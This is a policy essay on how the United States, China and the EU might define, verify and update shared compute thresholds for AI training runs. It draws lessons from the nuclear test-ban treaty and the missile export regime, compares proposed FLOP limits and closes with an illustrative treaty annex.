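The committee had classified evidence and reached a more cautious verdict than either side of the public argument. It could rule out any major Soviet violation, but it could not tell whether the Soviets had complied fully or committed a few slight breaches, for which it saw no clear military reason. Calibration at the test sites and better knowledge of Soviet geology had lowered American estimates of past yields.

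The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, credits the joint experiments for this outcome. The physicist David Hafemeister, who worked on the ratification, concluded from this and two other treaties that raising technical questions early makes them much less political when a legislature votes.

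The 150-kiloton limit never changed. A joint commission could amend the monitoring procedures, and the Senate committee worried that the commission might weaken them without consulting the Senate. The limit had lost some of its importance by then, because more accurate missiles needed smaller warheads and designers had learned to predict high yields from smaller tests. Narrower disputes continued. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* reports that the American government later questioned whether Russia had met its duty to notify it of certain activities between 1995 and 2018.

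### Range and payload in the Missile Technology Control Regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a group of supplier states that limit exports of missiles and drones able to carry weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest category covers complete systems that can deliver at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. The MTCR asks its members to apply the "greatest restraint" to these exports, though each member still decides case by case.

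The line is harder to apply with two numbers than with one, because a missile with a lighter load flies farther. Suppose a seller advertises a range of 280 kilometres with a 600-kilogram warhead. If the same missile could carry 500 kilograms for 310 kilometres, it belongs in the strict category despite its advertised range. MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) therefore requires governments to consider the ability to trade range against payload.

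This works only if everyone measures range and payload in the same way. The members define range as the greatest distance over the Earth's surface that the system can travel in stable flight, and they fix the conditions:

- The missile or drone has a full load of fuel, in a standard atmosphere without wind.
- A rocket follows the trajectory that takes it farthest, and a drone flies at its most fuel-efficient speed and height.
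- A drone's range is the one-way distance, so a seller can't halve it by assuming that the drone must return.
- Limits on operation, such as the reach of a radio link, don't reduce the figure.

Payload is all the mass a system carries or delivers that isn't needed to keep it in flight. Because designs differ, the annex lists what counts as payload separately for ballistic missiles, space launchers, research rockets, cruise missiles and other drones. A missile with a 450-kilogram warhead, 30 kilograms of decoys and 30 kilograms of removable mounts has a payload of 510 kilograms, which puts it above the threshold. It would be below the threshold if only the warhead counted.

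The missile states' dispute resembled the argument over which activities count toward training compute, and they settled it item by item. Their rule for range also works much like total processing performance (TPP), since both assume the most favourable conditions the hardware allows and ignore how the buyer intends to operate it.

The members seem to have taken time to reach this level of detail. An older version of the annex that the South African Government put into its law already contains the trade-off clause, but doesn't mark "range" and "payload" as specially defined terms.

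Each exporting government assesses missiles from their designs, and no inspector tests them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the guidelines as an informal standard, not a treaty. A government that disagrees with another's decision can complain, but no court can settle the dispute. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones flying slower than 800 kilometres per hour as less sensitive, although the other members hadn't agreed to change the text.

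The rest of the annex changes much more often than the 300-kilometre and 500-kilogram figures. In June 2023 the members revised 13 entries on items such as engine parts and test equipment, according to the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2023). The March 2024 edition changed one, on a type of high-strength steel. A second category with looser controls reduces the pressure to change the main threshold. It includes systems that can fly 300 kilometres with any payload, and members have more flexibility over these sales, according to the MTCR's handbook (2017).

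### Where the comparisons fail

Seismic stations around the world could readily detect and identify an explosion of 150 kilotons, so Washington and Moscow argued only about its size. Computation produces no such signal, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP can take up a small part of a large data centre, where its chips look the same from outside as chips serving customers. A rival would have to learn that the run took place before it could argue about the run's size.

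A rival that knows about a training run faces a problem similar to the one in Kazakhstan. It can learn something observable, such as the number of chip-hours, but needs a conversion factor that the other side knows best. This factor depended on the local rock for explosions, and depends on utilisation and number format for training runs. Together, those two unknowns can leave a sixfold range, somewhat wider than the fourfold spread, from 75 to 300 kilotons, that contributed to a decade of accusations.

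The method of the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, would transfer only in part to compute. Two states could run the same agreed workload on each other's clusters and compare the declared operations with their own measurements. But the geology of Semipalatinsk did not change, so a single calibration remained useful for years. A developer controls its software and can change it to get a different utilisation from the same chips, so inspectors would have to repeat the calibration or read utilisation from the chips during the run.

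A kiloton means the same thing to everyone, and American and Soviet negotiators didn't have to decide whether the energy of an earlier failed test counted toward the next one. Negotiators on training compute would have to agree on what to include before they could discuss how to measure it. The missile definitions are a better guide, but developers can keep training a model after release, whereas a missile's range is fixed once it is built. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examine how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that another state could check. They caution that the methods for checking vary in maturity.

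The missile line and the nuclear limit kept their numbers for decades, but the limit on computers rose about 730-fold in eight years and then needed a new formula. An AI limit would have to be adjusted for that growth in hardware and for better algorithms, which let a developer do more with the same compute. The nuclear treaty had a mild version of this problem when designers learned to extrapolate from smaller tests, but that took many years.

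The two export arrangements are also weaker evidence of agreement between rivals than their membership suggests. Their members were suppliers that shared an interest in keeping certain goods from other countries. They accepted lost sales but could still build any computer or missile they liked. China was among the countries that the computer limits were meant to restrain, and its domestically built clusters helped push those limits up. In an agreement on training compute, China would be a party, and it would have to restrict its own companies and would have its own doubts about US figures.

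Only the nuclear treaty put rivals under the same limit and eventually let them measure each other's tests. It succeeded under favorable conditions, because both sides had already tested their bigger warheads and the limit allowed most of what they still wanted to do. Even so, they observed the limit for 14 years before agreeing on how to verify it.

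## Where should a common threshold sit, and how should it change?

The 150-kiloton limit left the nuclear powers plenty of room to keep testing, and proposals for an AI agreement differ on how much room to leave developers. The proposed bans on training runs start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and licensing or monitoring starts anywhere from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP. Any threshold would also become outdated quickly, because developers keep learning to do more with the same compute.

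### How each proposed ban follows from its aim

Koopmanschap and Barten found training limits in four of the eight proposals they compared. The others deal mainly with verification and don't specify a limit. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues sets the lowest threshold for a ban, and Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre set the highest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs, sets a threshold between them. The last column of the table assumes FP16 and 35% utilisation.

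| Proposal | Ban above | Licensing or monitoring above | H100s needed to reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of older models | 10^22 FLOP | 330 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | 3,300 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, and changes that make a model more capable | 334,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 334,000 |

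Scher and colleagues want to stop progress, for decades if necessary, towards superintelligence, which is AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task. They would therefore ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the near-frontier models of mid-2025 used. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and they estimate that 50 to 100 existing models exceed the limit. They argue that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so the limit should leave a margin for mistakes and for better algorithms.

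Their lower ban, 10^23, deals with those existing models. Many have public weights, so governments can't recall them but can still stop large further training runs. The monitoring threshold is 10^22 because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach that amount, which makes it hard for a hobbyist to exceed it by accident. Models of that size have so far been harmless. Monitoring the medium-sized runs above 10^22 would also show inspectors whether algorithms were still improving.

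The 10^25 figure for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less firm than the table suggests. The survey lists it as a ban, but their paper gives it only as an example, taken from regulatory proposals, of a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny. They want a temporary halt and an expert panel that regularly revises the limit.

Aguirre would block superintelligence and human-level general AI while other kinds of AI continue, and Miotti and colleagues also want to hold off superintelligence. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is about twice the size of the largest known run, Grok 4, so it would not outlaw any known model. It would also allow substantial progress. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a run at the ceiling two years from now would be equivalent to a run of 9 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, or 18 times Grok 4. Anyone who thinks current models are already close to being dangerous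 would consider that ceiling far too high.

A government that only wants to know about large runs can choose a number for convenience. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes 10^26 operations as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny, which could include an audit before training starts. The United States chose 10^26 for reporting under the 2023 executive order, but the Treasury bans certain American investments in Chinese AI systems trained with more than 10^25.

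### A low ban is harder to police

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, because such sites need large and distinctive cooling equipment. The estimate comes from a single open study, in which a computer program detected every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

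In 100 days, 10,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Satellites might miss a site of that size, which could break a ban on runs above 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP but would need more than nine years to break one set at 10^27. Scher and colleagues would compensate by tracking every new chip from the factory into a monitored facility, but this would not cover chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million of the 20.2 million AI chips made so far could remain unaccounted for, and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only a few hundred.

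### What better algorithms do to a fixed number

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate, and one twice as fast, to a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

| Years from now | FLOP needed, threefold gains | H100s for 100 days | FLOP needed, sixfold gains | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
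| 0 | 10^25 | 3,300 | 10^25 | 3,300 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 560 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 370 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 93 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 120 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 16 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 14 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 1 |

Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100s without inspection. Within five years at the slower rate, or three at the faster rate, those chips could do what takes 3,300 today. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

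This is why their draft would also restrict research into better algorithms and allow only approved techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. These restrictions are the most intrusive part of the draft, but the FLOP limits wouldn't stay effective for long without them.

Nobody knows the current rate of progress well. Erben and colleagues explain that experiments at the scale of frontier models are prohibitively expensive, and suggest that regulators pay for ablation studies, which remove one technique at a time to see how much it contributes. Two rival states would also have the problem that each knows only its own unpublished methods.

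The AI Act lists hardware efficiency as a reason to adjust its threshold. Heim calls this somewhat misplaced, because better chips make each operation cheaper but don't change how many operations a model needs. Better chips do matter for enforcement, since the same training run then fits into a smaller building.

### Ability that developers add later

Developers can make a finished model more capable with far less compute than its pre-training took. DeepSeek's further training for R1 used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the 4 × 10^24 total. That is eight times the limit that Scher and colleagues would set for existing models, so their draft would have prohibited it. But the direct preference optimisation that improved Tülu 405B's benchmark scores took only 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a twentieth of their lower threshold for monitoring.

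Erben and colleagues consider what would happen if developers stopped scaling up and kept improving old base models in this way. Capabilities would rise while compute totals hardly moved, and a regulator who lowered the threshold to catch the improved models would also catch many weak ones. They say this would make compute thresholds useless for prevention. They saw no sign of this shift in 2025, because training compute was still growing four- to fivefold a year.

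Distillation also weakens a ban, because a student model's compute total excludes the compute used to train its teacher. Suppose a treaty banned new training runs above 10^24 FLOP but let companies keep using a model trained with 10^26. A company could have the old model write training texts, then use them to train a student just within the limit. The ban would be looser for states with strong existing models, since they would have better teachers. Scher and colleagues' draft could prevent this only through its list of approved techniques.

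A model can also perform better without new training if it uses more compute on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews existing compute-threshold rules, found none that attaches a duty to inference. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways developers can reach frontier capability below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, or using unusually large amounts of compute on inference.

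*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the logarithms of training and inference compute, each with a weight:

S = a × log₁₀(training FLOP) + b × log₁₀(inference FLOP)

With equal weights, ten times more inference raises the score as much as ten times more training. If b is half of a, it takes a hundred times more inference to match ten times more training. The formula is a sensible way to describe a system in use, but it would be awkward in a treaty. A developer can report one figure for a completed training run, but users may choose how long the model works on each question, so the same model could fall on either side of a limit. The parties would also have to agree on the weights and revise them as methods changed.

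### Do compute thresholds track risk?

In her influential 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that policymakers overestimated anyone's ability to predict which abilities appear at which scale. No publicly known model had passed 10^26 at the time, so the dispute was mostly about future models.

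Models from 2025 support part of her argument. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as near the frontier, at about 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates for Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 are roughly 40 and 115 times R1's total. Compute is clearly an imprecise way to rank models, and both R1 and gpt-oss-120B fall below the European threshold.

The lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, object that a FLOP threshold will always miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless ones. They point to architectures that need less compute, such as Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as transformers trained on more than six times as many tokens. They also worry that developers will stop training just below a threshold to avoid regulation and release a worse model as a result. That would be a perverse outcome for a reporting law, but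 under a treaty that bans larger runs, stopping below the threshold is compliance.

Politicians have been inconsistent about compute thresholds. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published between the two decisions, accepts thresholds as a standard tool but calls them imperfect proxies because they focus on what officials can measure.

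Heim replied, in an argument he later developed with Leonie Koessler, that a threshold is only a first filter and that other laws can deal with particular harms, including those from small models. Erben and colleagues add that the threshold needn't track a fixed level of ability. They would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This still works as efficiency improves, as long as developers put their savings into larger runs. They also think the alternatives are worse when a regulator needs a figure before deployment.

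This defence works well for a law that triggers an examination, because an expert then looks at the model and a mistaken selection does little harm. It works less well for a ban, which stops harmless runs above the threshold and allows dangerous ones below it. Scher and colleagues partly address this by letting an international technical body approve larger runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

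Scher and colleagues, who advocate a ban, would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they argue that nobody can reliably predict that before training. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that tests for dangerous abilities can't detect dangers nobody thought to test for. If both are right, a limit has to be based on something inspectors can know in advance, and compute is the obvious candidate. That is a reason to limit compute, but it doesn't help negotiators choose between 10^24 and 10^27.

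### Up or down?

Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to examine only the most advanced models must raise it as the largest runs grow, or the caseload will become unmanageable. If the aim is to keep a particular capability out of reach, the regulator must lower it as algorithms improve. Another reason to raise it, according to Erben and colleagues, is that society may adapt to a capability and find it less dangerous than before.

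In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) criticises the European threshold for staying fixed while frontier training compute doubles about every six months. The AI Act allows updates but contains no formula for them. The next table shows where different rules would put the threshold after two years if the largest training run, now about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, grew four- to fivefold a year.

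| Rule | Threshold now | Threshold in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the European number alone | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Stay at a tenth of the largest known run | 5 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Move to 10^26, then rise with the largest runs | 10^26 | 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Hold capability constant, with threefold yearly gains | 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Hold capability constant, with sixfold yearly gains | 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^23 |

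Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 now and review it twice a year. They think 10^25 covers too many models, including some from the previous generation that probably pose no systemic risk. When an ability spreads to smaller models, they would use other legal tools first and lower the threshold only as a last resort. The EU can take this approach because it can designate individual models. Rival states would be much less willing to give each other that power, so a treaty would depend more heavily on the threshold itself.

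### Updating between a leading and a trailing state

A fixed threshold is the easiest kind to write down and check. A low one removes much of the leader's hardware advantage, because any state with a serious AI industry can get the 3,300 H100s needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP. A run at a ceiling of 10^27 would need about 334,000, roughly an eighth of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's stock. The trailing state would have the same right as the leader to train at that scale but would probably do so later.

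The leader would also keep the models it had already trained. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made its parties scrap dozens of large warships, so states have accepted limits below what they already had. Yet Scher and colleagues' own draft would let companies keep running existing models. A trailing state could reasonably see this as a permanent disadvantage. Belfield suggests giving access to the latest chips only to states that join. This would give a trailing state something in return, but the United States would then be supplying hardware that it now restricts.

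Tying the threshold to the largest known run keeps it current without negotiation. This makes sense only for reporting or examination, since under a ban any run big enough to raise the threshold would be illegal. Between rivals, what the trailing state had to report would depend on the leader's newest model. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run and the leader trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^26, and a rival at Grok 4's scale could stop reporting just as it was catching up. Each side could also influence the threshold by what it disclosed. Erben and colleagues warn that companies might do this, and they note that the method ignores better algorithms.

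At scheduled reviews, Erben and colleagues would have experts look at how many models the threshold catches, how much recent models have improved and how efficient training has become. If reviews took place every six months, the EU would have to set each threshold with about twofold growth in mind. It could also publish a non-binding forecast, because a training run takes two to six months and a company needs to know which rules will apply when it ends. Companies might still time their runs and disclosures around the reviews. Partly for that reason, Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, although this would give companies less warning of changes.

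Rival states would have to negotiate each review, and the side that benefited from the current threshold could refuse to change it. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the head of its technical body change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it, so either country could restore the old limit by withholding approval. The parties could instead agree on an automatic schedule, such as dividing the ceiling by three each year unless both consented to stop, so that stalling would no longer preserve the old limit. However, errors in the chosen rate would compound. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the ceiling would be four times too high after two years.

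Capability tests could correct the guess. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose using a broad set of tests to recalibrate the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. If a run of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP produced the scores that used to take 10^25, the limit would fall to a quarter of its previous level. They would add a substantial safety margin because current tests are imprecise. In an agreement between rivals, however, a state that reported a more efficient method would reveal that the method exists and then face a lower limit. A state short of chips would have the strongest reason to hide such a method, since it relies on efficiency to keep up. Inspectors could learn some of this without voluntary reports if they saw the code for every run above 10^22 FLOP and could test the resulting models, as in Scher and colleagues' draft.

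Adding a spending test, like the $100 million in New York's original bill, protects smaller developers but ties the rule to chip prices. At $1.80 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $144 million. If the price of computation fell by a third, the same run would cost less than $100 million and fall outside the rule, though the model would be just as capable. Rival states would also have to agree on a price for chips that one of them might subsidise or own. A revenue test, like California's, would work even less well between rival states, because a government laboratory may have no revenue.

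## How could Washington, Beijing and Brussels reach common definitions?

None of the three governments has publicly proposed a shared compute metric. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in 2026, but it has dealt with accidents, testing and military use. The EU is not part of that dialogue and already counts compute under its own law. The three could most easily agree on a list of the activities that count toward a compute total, since each could then keep its own threshold. Even that would require developers to disclose figures they now keep private.

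### The dialogue between the United States and China

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), China presented government talks on AI as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, while Washington issued no parallel statement. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

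Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Trump administration uses this name for AI in general. Three days after the summit, a Chinese spokesperson was still calling it AI. If a treaty used the new name, its drafters would have to distinguish it from superintelligence in the older sense, which is what proposed bans are about.

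The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and according to TechRadar neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A brief report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), adds that they discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. So far the two governments have agreed only on broad principles, whereas a compute metric depends almost entirely on definitions.

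### What each side wants

The American government wants to talk about safety while staying ahead. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said he and Xi both want regulations.

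In an essay for ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI describes asking people in Washington how large a lead America needed before it could slow down. No one had a clear answer, and Qian infers from American policy that the implicit one is "the larger, the better". A government that thinks this way would struggle to name a ceiling it could accept.

With a shared metric, Washington would learn more about Chinese training runs and chip stocks, which outsiders can now estimate only to within an order of magnitude. In return, American companies would have to do most of the reporting, because they train most of the largest models. Washington would also lose some of its freedom to rewrite chip metrics on its own.

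Chinese officials support international rules and object to American chip controls. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that in September a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to continue the bilateral dialogue. In November the ministry called the new American rule on remote access "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule went against understandings between the two countries' leaders.

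China also objects to US-led groups that exclude it. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and India, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. A Chinese spokesperson responded that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China would probably reject a compute metric drafted by that group, whatever its technical merits.

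Joint drafting would give China a say over definitions that Washington and Brussels now write without it. But China would have to reveal how much computing power it has. Some of its chips arrived in breach of American rules, so an honest declaration could help American prosecutors find the suppliers. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place. This is an American reading of Chinese interests, but it fits what Chinese officials say about chip controls.

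The EU has publicly committed itself to more than the United States or China has. In September it joined 22 political leaders in a declaration asking governments to build common standards and report serious incidents to one another. Neither the United States nor China signed. According to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in India's The Tribune, the signatories also want the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The declaration refers to capability, whereas the EU's own law sets a numerical threshold for compute.

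Brussels would gain most if the others adopted its way of counting, because its rules would then already match theirs. It would find a compromise harder, since a recital in the AI Act commits the Commission to counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. Unlike Washington or Beijing, Brussels can already demand compute figures from both American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe, although it could not simply pass one side's figures to the other.

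### Four designs

Any agreement has to turn a general aim into a claim that another state can check. A joint American, Chinese and European paper by Shih and colleagues, which appeared five days after the Shenzhen meeting, discusses three complementary ways to check such claims: verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. For compute, oversight could mean auditors reading a developer's logs, and proof could mean cryptographic evidence that total compute stayed below a limit, without revealing the details of the model. Infrastructure could mean counters in chips or data centres.

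The designs differ most in how much they reveal. Take the developer with 20,000 H100s from the earlier example.

| Design | The least that other governments would learn |
|---|---|
| One shared threshold of 10^26, with the Commission's count | One run exceeded 10^26 |
| One counting method, separate thresholds | The run took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Conversion table between existing rules | Pre-training took 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, reinforcement learning 2.5 × 10^25 and private training texts 3 × 10^25 |
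| Limit on hardware alone | The developer has 20,000 H100s, with nothing about the model |

#### One shared threshold

The same threshold and the same method of counting compute would apply in every jurisdiction. Other governments would need to know only whether each run crossed the threshold, so proof-based verification would be most useful here, if the technique matures. Without it, an auditor would still need the records behind the total.

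The United States might soon adopt the same threshold as the EU. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, says Anthropic wrote a draft bill, now circulating in Congress, that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. But the two would also need to count compute the same way. If the American law counted it as California does, a model whose developer generated a lot of private training text could be above 10^25 in Europe and below it in the United States.

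Sacks opposes the number itself. He argues that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models (roughly 10^27), and that compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate for the largest known run is half his figure, which still puts the threshold fifty times below the frontier.

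Who benefits from a shared threshold depends on the rule it triggers. Epoch AI's 2025 list included two models trained with more than 10^26 operations, both American. If developers had been required to report models above that level, Beijing would have learned about two American models and Washington would have learned nothing. A ban on training above that level would favour the United States, since its companies could keep the large models they had already trained.

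A president who dislikes the number could also revoke it, as Trump did with the 2023 executive order, and the other parties would then have little reason to keep it.

#### One counting method, separate thresholds

Governments could count compute the same way while setting different thresholds, much as the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement shared one formula for computers but applied different limits. Europe could keep its threshold of 10^25 operations and California its 10^26, and China could adopt the method without setting a threshold. Developers would report their total in a standard form to their own government, which could choose whether to share it with the others.

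This design favours the EU, because the Commission has the most detailed official rules for counting compute and drafters would probably start from them. It also suits companies that sell in several markets, since they would have to do the calculation only once. Each government would keep control of its own threshold, which makes this the least threatening of the four designs.

American law is the weak point. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that the voluntary accord technology firms signed at the White House in September doesn't require reports to regulators either. Compute is in the same position, so Washington could agree to a counting method that no federal law obliged anyone to use, while California and New York kept their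 own definitions.

China would find it easier to impose the method. Lee and Hedlin say that its internet regulator recently began requiring safety tests and traceability for models, and a compute figure could be one more item to report. But if each government decided alone how to treat a new training technique, the common method could split into three versions within a few years.

#### A conversion table

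A conversion table works well for chips because their peak speeds are fixed. Training totals are harder to convert because the ratio between them varies by developer. In the example, the Commission's total is 1.38 times California's, but the ratio can be exactly 1 for a developer that generates no private data and could be 3 or more for one that generates a lot. Officials would need the amount of compute for each activity, which they could then add up under any rule.

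Those amounts are commercially sensitive. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, the work after pre-training, rose from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pre-training fell from 67% to 7%. Companies now compete partly on how they divide compute between the two. A Chinese competitor would learn a good deal from an honest breakdown, which would be reason enough for Washington to resist disclosure.

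The table suits governments that already have thresholds, because none of them would have to change its law. China has no threshold to convert to, so the table would mostly be useful to Brussels, Sacramento and Seoul. It would also have to be updated whenever one of them amended its rule or developers invented an activity it didn't cover.

#### A limit on hardware alone

Governments would declare the number, types and locations of their chips, but nothing about models. Counters in chips or data centres suit this design well because the parties care about physical capacity, not the purpose of each computing job.

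An equal cap for each country would limit the United States first, since it has far more computing power. A cap set as a share of America's stock, like the 10% that John Moolenaar proposed, would keep China behind by definition. Brussels would have the least at stake, because its compute thresholds apply to models, not chips.

Washington and Beijing have been least willing to discuss this design, and they left chip controls out of the September talks. American lawmakers are negotiating to put three export-control measures into defence legislation that Congress must pass by the end of 2026, and one of them would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Beijing would have trouble telling a tracking system built for a treaty from one built to enforce American controls.

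Washington could offer chips in exchange for declarations, but that offer has lost some of its appeal. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that NVIDIA said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping its licensed data-centre chips of the H100's generation, including the H200, to China. The better China gets at making its own chips, the less it needs the bargain, and the more the outcome depends on how the parties rate a Huawei chip.

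### An illustrative technical annex

The eight clauses here are the author's illustration, and no government has proposed them. They combine a shared counting method with a declaration of hardware. Each party would keep its own thresholds and decide what happens when one is crossed.

1. Unit. Developers report training compute as a number of operations. One multiplication or one addition counts as one operation, for floating-point numbers and integers alike.
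2. Counted activities. Developers report three amounts and their sum: pre-training; all later training, including the answers a model generates for reinforcement learning; and the generation of synthetic data for training, including discarded samples and data that the developer later publishes. If a model starts from another model's weights, the earlier compute carries over. Developers list recomputation separately and leave it out of the sum.
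3. Precision. Every operation counts once, whatever its bit length. Developers state the share of operations in each number format.
4. Chip conversion. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second, without sparsity. Governments also exchange the number of chips of each type, so that any party can recalculate on another scale.
5. Cluster. Chips belong to one cluster if they work on the same training run, wherever they are. Each government declares every cluster of at least 1,000 H100-equivalents that its companies own or rent, at home or abroad.
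6. Tolerance. The true total may exceed the declared one by at most 30%, or by 10% if the developer keeps complete logs. If two estimates differ, the higher one applies.
7. Update. A joint technical group reviews clauses 2 to 5 every six months. A new chip enters the conversion table at its published peak speed until the group agrees on a measured one.
8. Disputes. A party that doubts a figure may see the supporting records within 30 days and may then ask for a joint test run on the cluster. A panel with one expert from each party and a neutral chair publishes its own estimate, which has no legal force.

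The figure of 1,000 is based on Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations, the lowest that any party now applies to frontier models. In FP8 at 60% utilisation, 1,000 H100s perform about 1.03 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, so a smaller cluster would need more than 100 days to reach the threshold even under very favourable conditions. Newer chips weaken this reasoning. About 400 GB300s also make 1,000 H100-equivalents, and if developers learned to train in FP4, those chips could reach three times the threshold in the same period.

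Beijing would object mainly to clause 5, which would require it to list clusters that Chinese companies rent in places like Malaysia. The American rule of November is meant to shut these down. Without a promise that Washington wouldn't use the list for enforcement, Chinese officials would be foolish to provide it.

Chinese negotiators would also dislike clause 4. Its scale, based on 16-bit peak speed, may overrate Huawei's chips, and it rates NVIDIA's newest chips lower than the US government's own export score does. Both effects help the United States.

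Clause 2 is awkward for Chinese companies too, because it has a line for reporting how much synthetic data they used. American executives and officials want to stop Chinese developers from distilling American models, so an honest answer could be used as evidence in a complaint.

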